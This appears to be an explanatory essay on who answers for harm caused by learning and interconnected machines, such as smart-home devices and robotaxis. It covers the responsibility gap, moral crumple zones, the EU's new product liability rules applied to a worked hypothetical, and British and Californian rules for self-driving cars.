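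One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. In another, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a child. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

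The usual reply is that designers and operators are still responsible for putting the machine into use. Although the maker of the robot pet could not foresee that particular gallop, it could foresee that a robot which experiments with its gait near children will sometimes hit one, and it could have limited the robot's speed. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, accepting that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. He treats that as a separate matter, but it may be enough for a victim to claim compensation.

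The reply does not cover a maker that took every reasonable precaution. Perhaps nobody deserves blame in that case, but the same can be true when the machine does not learn. Matthias himself describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of their own, and society bears the cost.

Responsibility can also be unclear when devices follow fixed rules, if many parties contribute to the harm. Plant owners, grid operators and regulators all had a part in the Spanish blackout, and none of the equipment used machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that, in general, responsibility becomes harder to assign as systems of people and technology become more complex.

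### Blame that falls on the nearest person

Blame can also fall wrongly on an operator of an automated system who had little control over its failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash, because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but points out that the designers had left out the gauge and the managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

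She applies the idea to an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. The case fits her account only partly, because federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone instead of the road.

Networked devices create more such positions. A remote assistant who answers a request every minute, or a resident who approves the fortieth command of the day, is the last person involved in the decision. Requiring a human to confirm every action can therefore shift the blame to that person without giving them real control.

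### Four ways to be answerable

Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together. The responsibility gap looks smaller when the two are separated, as the example of the robot pet that injures a child shows.

| Kind of responsibility | Question | What it usually requires | Who might answer for the robot pet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Who deserves blame? | Knowledge and control | An engineer who ignored a warning |
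| Compensation | Who pays the victim? | Fault, or only a defect under product liability law | The manufacturer, even if it was careful |
| Regulatory | Who must prevent, report or correct the danger? | A breach of a rule | A manufacturer that failed to report a known flaw |
| Criminal | Whom may the state punish? | Intent, recklessness or negligence | A manager who hid test results |

A company can thus owe compensation even when nobody is to blame. But the victim still has to identify a defective product, which is difficult when several devices cause the harm together.

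### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, entitles people to compensation for harm from defective products without having to prove fault. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a start date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected by one day. A product is placed on the market when it is first supplied in the EU, so if a maker delivers a heater to a shop in November 2026 and the shop sells it in February, the 1985 directive applies.

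Several provisions matter for networked devices. The numbered articles are binding, while the recitals in the preamble explain how to read them.

- **Software:** It counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud (Article 4 and recital 13). Free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.
- **Continued learning:** Courts must consider how a product's ability to learn after sale affects its safety (Article 7(2)(c)). Under recital 32, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm.
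- **Interconnection:** Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it (Article 7(2)(d)).
- **Updates:** A maker that can still update a product stays liable for defects that arise later from its software, or from a lack of necessary safety updates (Article 11(2)).
- **Lost connections:** A product that becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection can be defective (recital 17).
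- **Intruders:** A maker's liability for a defective product does not shrink because someone else, such as a hacker, helped to cause the damage (Article 13(1)).

Under the rule on continued learning, which is a legal answer to Matthias, the maker of the robot pet can't escape liability by showing that it never programmed the robot to gallop. The maker may still have a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, regardless of what the maker itself knew.

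The Directive covers only harm to natural persons: death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. The owner of a factory that stops during a blackout cannot claim compensation under it, nor can a passenger whose only loss is a flight missed while stuck behind a stalled robotaxi. They may still have claims under other national laws.

### Which countries are ready

EU governments must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026),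 dated a week later, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished, so its count was already out of date.

Other countries will probably be late. A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted on 4 December that the government had not yet published a draft.

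A delay can cost victims money because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret the old national law in line with the Directive where they can, but they can't rewrite it. In Austria, where the new law was still in consultation in November, the old law deducts €500 from every claim for property damage. Kosmo's *Schluss mit dem 500-Euro-Selbstbehalt* gives the example of a faulty appliance that causes €420 of damage to a kitchen cupboard. The owner gets nothing under the old product liability law and the full amount under the new one.

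Victims' rights will still differ between countries after every EU member state has put the product liability directive into national law. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden chose wording that may make it easier for claimants to use a presumption. Finland also denies makers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products.

### A heater, a window motor and an AI hub

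Suppose a family in Germany buys a heater, a motor that opens a window and an AI hub that controls both. Each product comes from a different maker and was first supplied in January 2027. As in the smart-home example, the heater starts at 3 pm to have the room warm by 6 pm, sunshine adds to the heat, and the motor opens the window when the room rises above 26 degrees. Here the hub has learned the family's hours by itself, and 26 degrees is the motor's factory setting. Rain then comes in through the open window and ruins the floor and several other things.

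Each device met its specification. The heater ran when the hub switched it on, the motor opened the window at the set temperature, and the hub had the room warm by 6 pm.

| Loss | Can the family claim it under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Floor, €6,000 | Yes |
| Piano used at home and for paid lessons, €3,000 | Yes, because mixed use is covered |
| Recovery of family photos from a soaked drive, €500 | Yes, if there was no free backup |
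| Laptop used only for work, €1,500 | No |
| Window motor, €400 | Not if the motor is the defective product |
| Jewellery stolen through the open window | Doubtful, because Article 6 covers damage and destruction but does not mention theft |

The family can therefore claim at least €9,500. Under Article 10(1), it must prove the damage, a defect and the causal link between them. The damage is easy to photograph, and if the devices kept records, the chain of events is also fairly clear: the hub started the heater, the heater warmed the room and the motor opened the window.

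The hard part is proving a defect. The makers can't win just by showing that their devices met their own specifications, because the test under Article 7 is the safety the public is entitled to expect. Complying with a legal requirement is a defence only if that requirement caused the defect. A warning in the manual alone does not make an unsafe product safe.

The case against the hub's maker is probably the strongest. The hub could read the room temperature and the window's position, so it could have switched off the heater or closed the window. Its maker could reply that the hub was meant to heat the room and was never sold as protection against rain.

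The motor's maker should have expected heaters in living rooms, and a motor that opens windows in empty houses arguably needs a rain sensor. But the public may accept that a window that opens automatically lets in rain, as any open window does. The heater's maker has the best defence, since its product merely gave off heat when another device switched it on.

### When one maker answers for another's product

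The family might also hold the heater's manufacturer liable for a defect in the hub. Under Article 8, a manufacturer is liable for defective components within its control, and a component can be a separate digital service or device that connects to the product. The hub is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplied it or consented to the connection.

Under Recital 18, a manufacturer does not give consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid a connection. The heater's maker is probably liable for the hub if it sold the two as a package, but probably not if it only printed a list of compatible hubs on the box. This keeps makers from being liable for every device a customer might connect, but it leaves a family that assembled its own system with three separate parties to claim against.

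If the court finds both the hub and the motor defective, Article 12 lets the family collect the full €9,500 from either maker. That maker can then seek a share from the other. If one company is bankrupt, the family can still collect the full amount from the other.

If the maker is outside the EU, the family can claim from the importer or the maker's authorised representative. If there is neither, it can claim from a company that stored and shipped the device. A shop is liable only if it cannot name a responsible company or its own supplier within a month. These rules should make it easier to claim for harm from cheap imported devices, though the German parliament has asked its government to examine whether authorised representatives need insurance.

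### Evidence and presumptions

The family doesn't have the hub's records or its learned model. Article 9 lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

Germany went further and let courts order disclosure from companies outside the lawsuit, such as cloud providers. If such a company refuses, the court can impose penalties, but the refusal does not create a presumption against the defendant. A&O Shearman also describes a procedure in which an independent expert examines source code or training data, at first without the opposing company seeing it.

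Before the change, the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) recorded objections from both sides at an expert hearing. A representative of German industry wanted stronger protection for trade secrets. A consumer association wanted victims to have access to evidence before suing, because a lawsuit is an expensive way to find out whether a claim is sound. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little need for this, since a company with good evidence would show it early to discourage a hopeless claim.

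Courts can also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, such as a bottle that explodes in normal use. That doesn't help the family here, because no device obviously malfunctioned. Article 10(4) may help more. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect is likely.

The Directive does not define "likely", which matters when several products are involved. Suppose the records are missing and the court is sure that exactly one device was defective, but puts the chance at 45% for the hub, 35% for the motor and 20% for the heater. If "likely" means more than 50%, the family loses against all three makers, although one of them sold a defective product. Some national laws have special rules for harm with several possible sources, but courts have not yet decided how those rules fit with the Directive.

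A court can only order a company to disclose evidence it has, so a maker that never kept records has little to hand over. The family gains a presumption from the missing records only if a law required the device to keep them.

The makers could also argue in their defence that nobody could have discovered the problem, though since at least 2018 researchers have described heaters that cause windows to open. If the family had chosen the 26-degree setting itself or ignored a safety update, the court could find the family careless and reduce its compensation.

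Home insurance might pay for the floor, and the insurer could then bring the claim in the family's place. The insurer has more money for experts than the family and may see the same combination of devices in many homes. But if a court finds that none of the three products was defective, no maker has to pay. Article 8(5) allows, but does not require, countries to set up compensation funds for victims who cannot hold anyone liable. This leaves a gap that comes more from the way the devices interact than from the hub's learning.

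### Duties before anyone is hurt

Compensation comes too late to stop a weakness from spreading through a fleet, so the EU's Cyber Resilience Act places duties on makers of products with digital elements, which include most connected household devices and robots. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. According to Legal 500's *EU Legislation Roundup* (2026), they must submit an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within one month or once a fix is available.

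The reporting duty would not cover every known weakness. When a researcher finds a flaw in a humanoid robot and tests it on his own machines, as Laflamme did with Unitree's G1, no attacker has exploited it yet. The maker has no duty to report the flaw under this rule, even if thousands of robots have it.

The Act's main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to sell products in a secure default configuration, without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and supply security updates during a support period. Preset passwords like those in the Polish substations would probably not meet these requirements. The Act does not cover most road vehicles, which have their own security rules.

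These duties also affect compensation. If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes the product was defective. A family whose heater overheats after a hack could then point to the missing security measure without explaining how the software works.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, automatic record-keeping and human oversight. Under the original text, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses, such as AI safety components in electricity supply or road traffic management, and on 2 August 2027 for AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as lifts and some machinery. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

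The hypothetical hub would probably not be high-risk on either timetable, because it controls the comfort of one home, not a town's heat supply. If so, these rules would not require its maker to keep the records the family needs. The Act also leaves most of the detailed requirements for self-driving cars to vehicle legislation.

### A named company for every self-driving car in Britain

Britain's product liability law dates from 1987. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) calls it no longer fit for purpose, partly because of AI. In October 2026, the commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation on extending the law to software and AI. According to its *Product liability* page, the commission also proposes presuming that a product is defective when proof is exceptionally difficult. Any new law will come after the commission's final recommendations,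 which are due in late 2027.

Northern Ireland has to adopt the EU rules under its special trade arrangements, but had made no reported progress by September, according to Eversheds Sutherland. The owners of the heater, motor and hub could therefore have stronger rights in Belfast than in Liverpool.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 largely settles in advance who is responsible for a self-driving car. The government authorises a vehicle only if a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, accepts responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The vehicle must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. If no one inside is ready to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey.

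A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, which directly protects against the problem that Elish describes. The protection ends if the car signals the person to take over and they fail to do so in time, so it depends on the quality of the warning. A person who gets a few seconds to understand a dangerous scene could still be blamed for what the car did.

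The government can order the company to correct a problem, fine it or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information, and senior managers can be guilty too. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, lets victims get compensation more quickly. The car's insurer pays them first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

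This arrangement settles in advance who answers for each car, but it is less complete when cars from two companies block each other, because both companies may show that their own car followed its rules and stopped safely. It is still mostly a plan, and the government aims to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

### Traffic violations without a driver in California

California's traffic law was written for human drivers, and police had no one to ticket when a driverless car broke it, but the state could restrict or suspend the company's permit. SFist reported that a labour activist complained ahead of the March 2026 hearing that human drivers can lose their licences while robotaxis have "no accountability". The second claim was an exaggeration, since the state already had those permit powers.

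A state law, AB 1777, changed this in July 2026. Police can send a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV can consider the notice, which is not a fine, when deciding whether to restrict the company's permit.

The law also requires companies to provide a dedicated phone line for emergency crews and a way for those crews to speak with someone through the car. When officials mark an area as closed, the company has two minutes to tell its cars to leave or avoid it. This would be useful around a single fire, but it is less certain to work in a blackout or a traffic jam, because a car can receive the order and still have no room to leave.

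The Fourth of July fireworks tested the new rules within days. Afterwards, San Francisco's mayor wrote to the state that its rules did not adequately cover major incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). He cited reports that the manual overrides for emergency crews had not worked as designed. Smith, the legal scholar who had analysed the December jams, told the station that keeping robotaxis away from big events could help temporarily but could not be a permanent answer, since people still need to get to work at night or to a hospital.

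Notices for individual violations also work poorly for a fleet. If police had sent one for each of the December stops, Waymo would have received more than 1,500 notices about what was largely one problem. A regulator that can restrict the whole fleet, as the DMV did with its freeway ban, can better address a shared fault. In late July, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from obstructing emergency crews and entering crime scenes, Mission Local reported.

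### Who gets to see the data

All of these laws depend on information the company holds. After the December blackout, Waymo at first called its count of stalled cars a trade secret and declined to say how long they had blocked traffic. At the March hearing, it also refused to say how many remote operators it had for each car, according to SFCTA.

The refusal to give a staffing ratio is odd, because Waymo had already published worldwide figures that work out to one assistant for every 43 cars. But that average does not show how many assistants were free to help in San Francisco on the evening of 20 December, which is what the city needed to know.

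Companies have a fair reason to protect some of this information, such as staffing ratios, which reveal their costs to competitors. They have much less reason to withhold the number of blocked intersections or the length of each stop, because those events took place on public streets and counting them reveals little about how the software works.

A claim could depend on the missing figures. Suppose a patient's condition worsened while an ambulance was stuck behind a stalled robotaxi. The patient would have to show how much of the delay came from the car and how much from the blackout, which would require knowing when the car stopped, when it sent a request for help and when someone answered.

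In an EU court, a patient with a plausible claim could ask for these records. Calling them trade secrets would not automatically keep them out of the case, though the judge could restrict who sees them. But only people already in court over a particular injury have this right, so a city that wants to know whether the fleet could cope with an earthquake can't use it.

Regulators therefore need rules that require companies to report even when no one sues. A company could give them the time, place and duration of every stop, and say how many requests were waiting and how many assistants were on duty. The regulator could publish the stops and keep the staffing figures confidential. Cities could then compare fleets before the next emergency, and victims would know which records to ask for.
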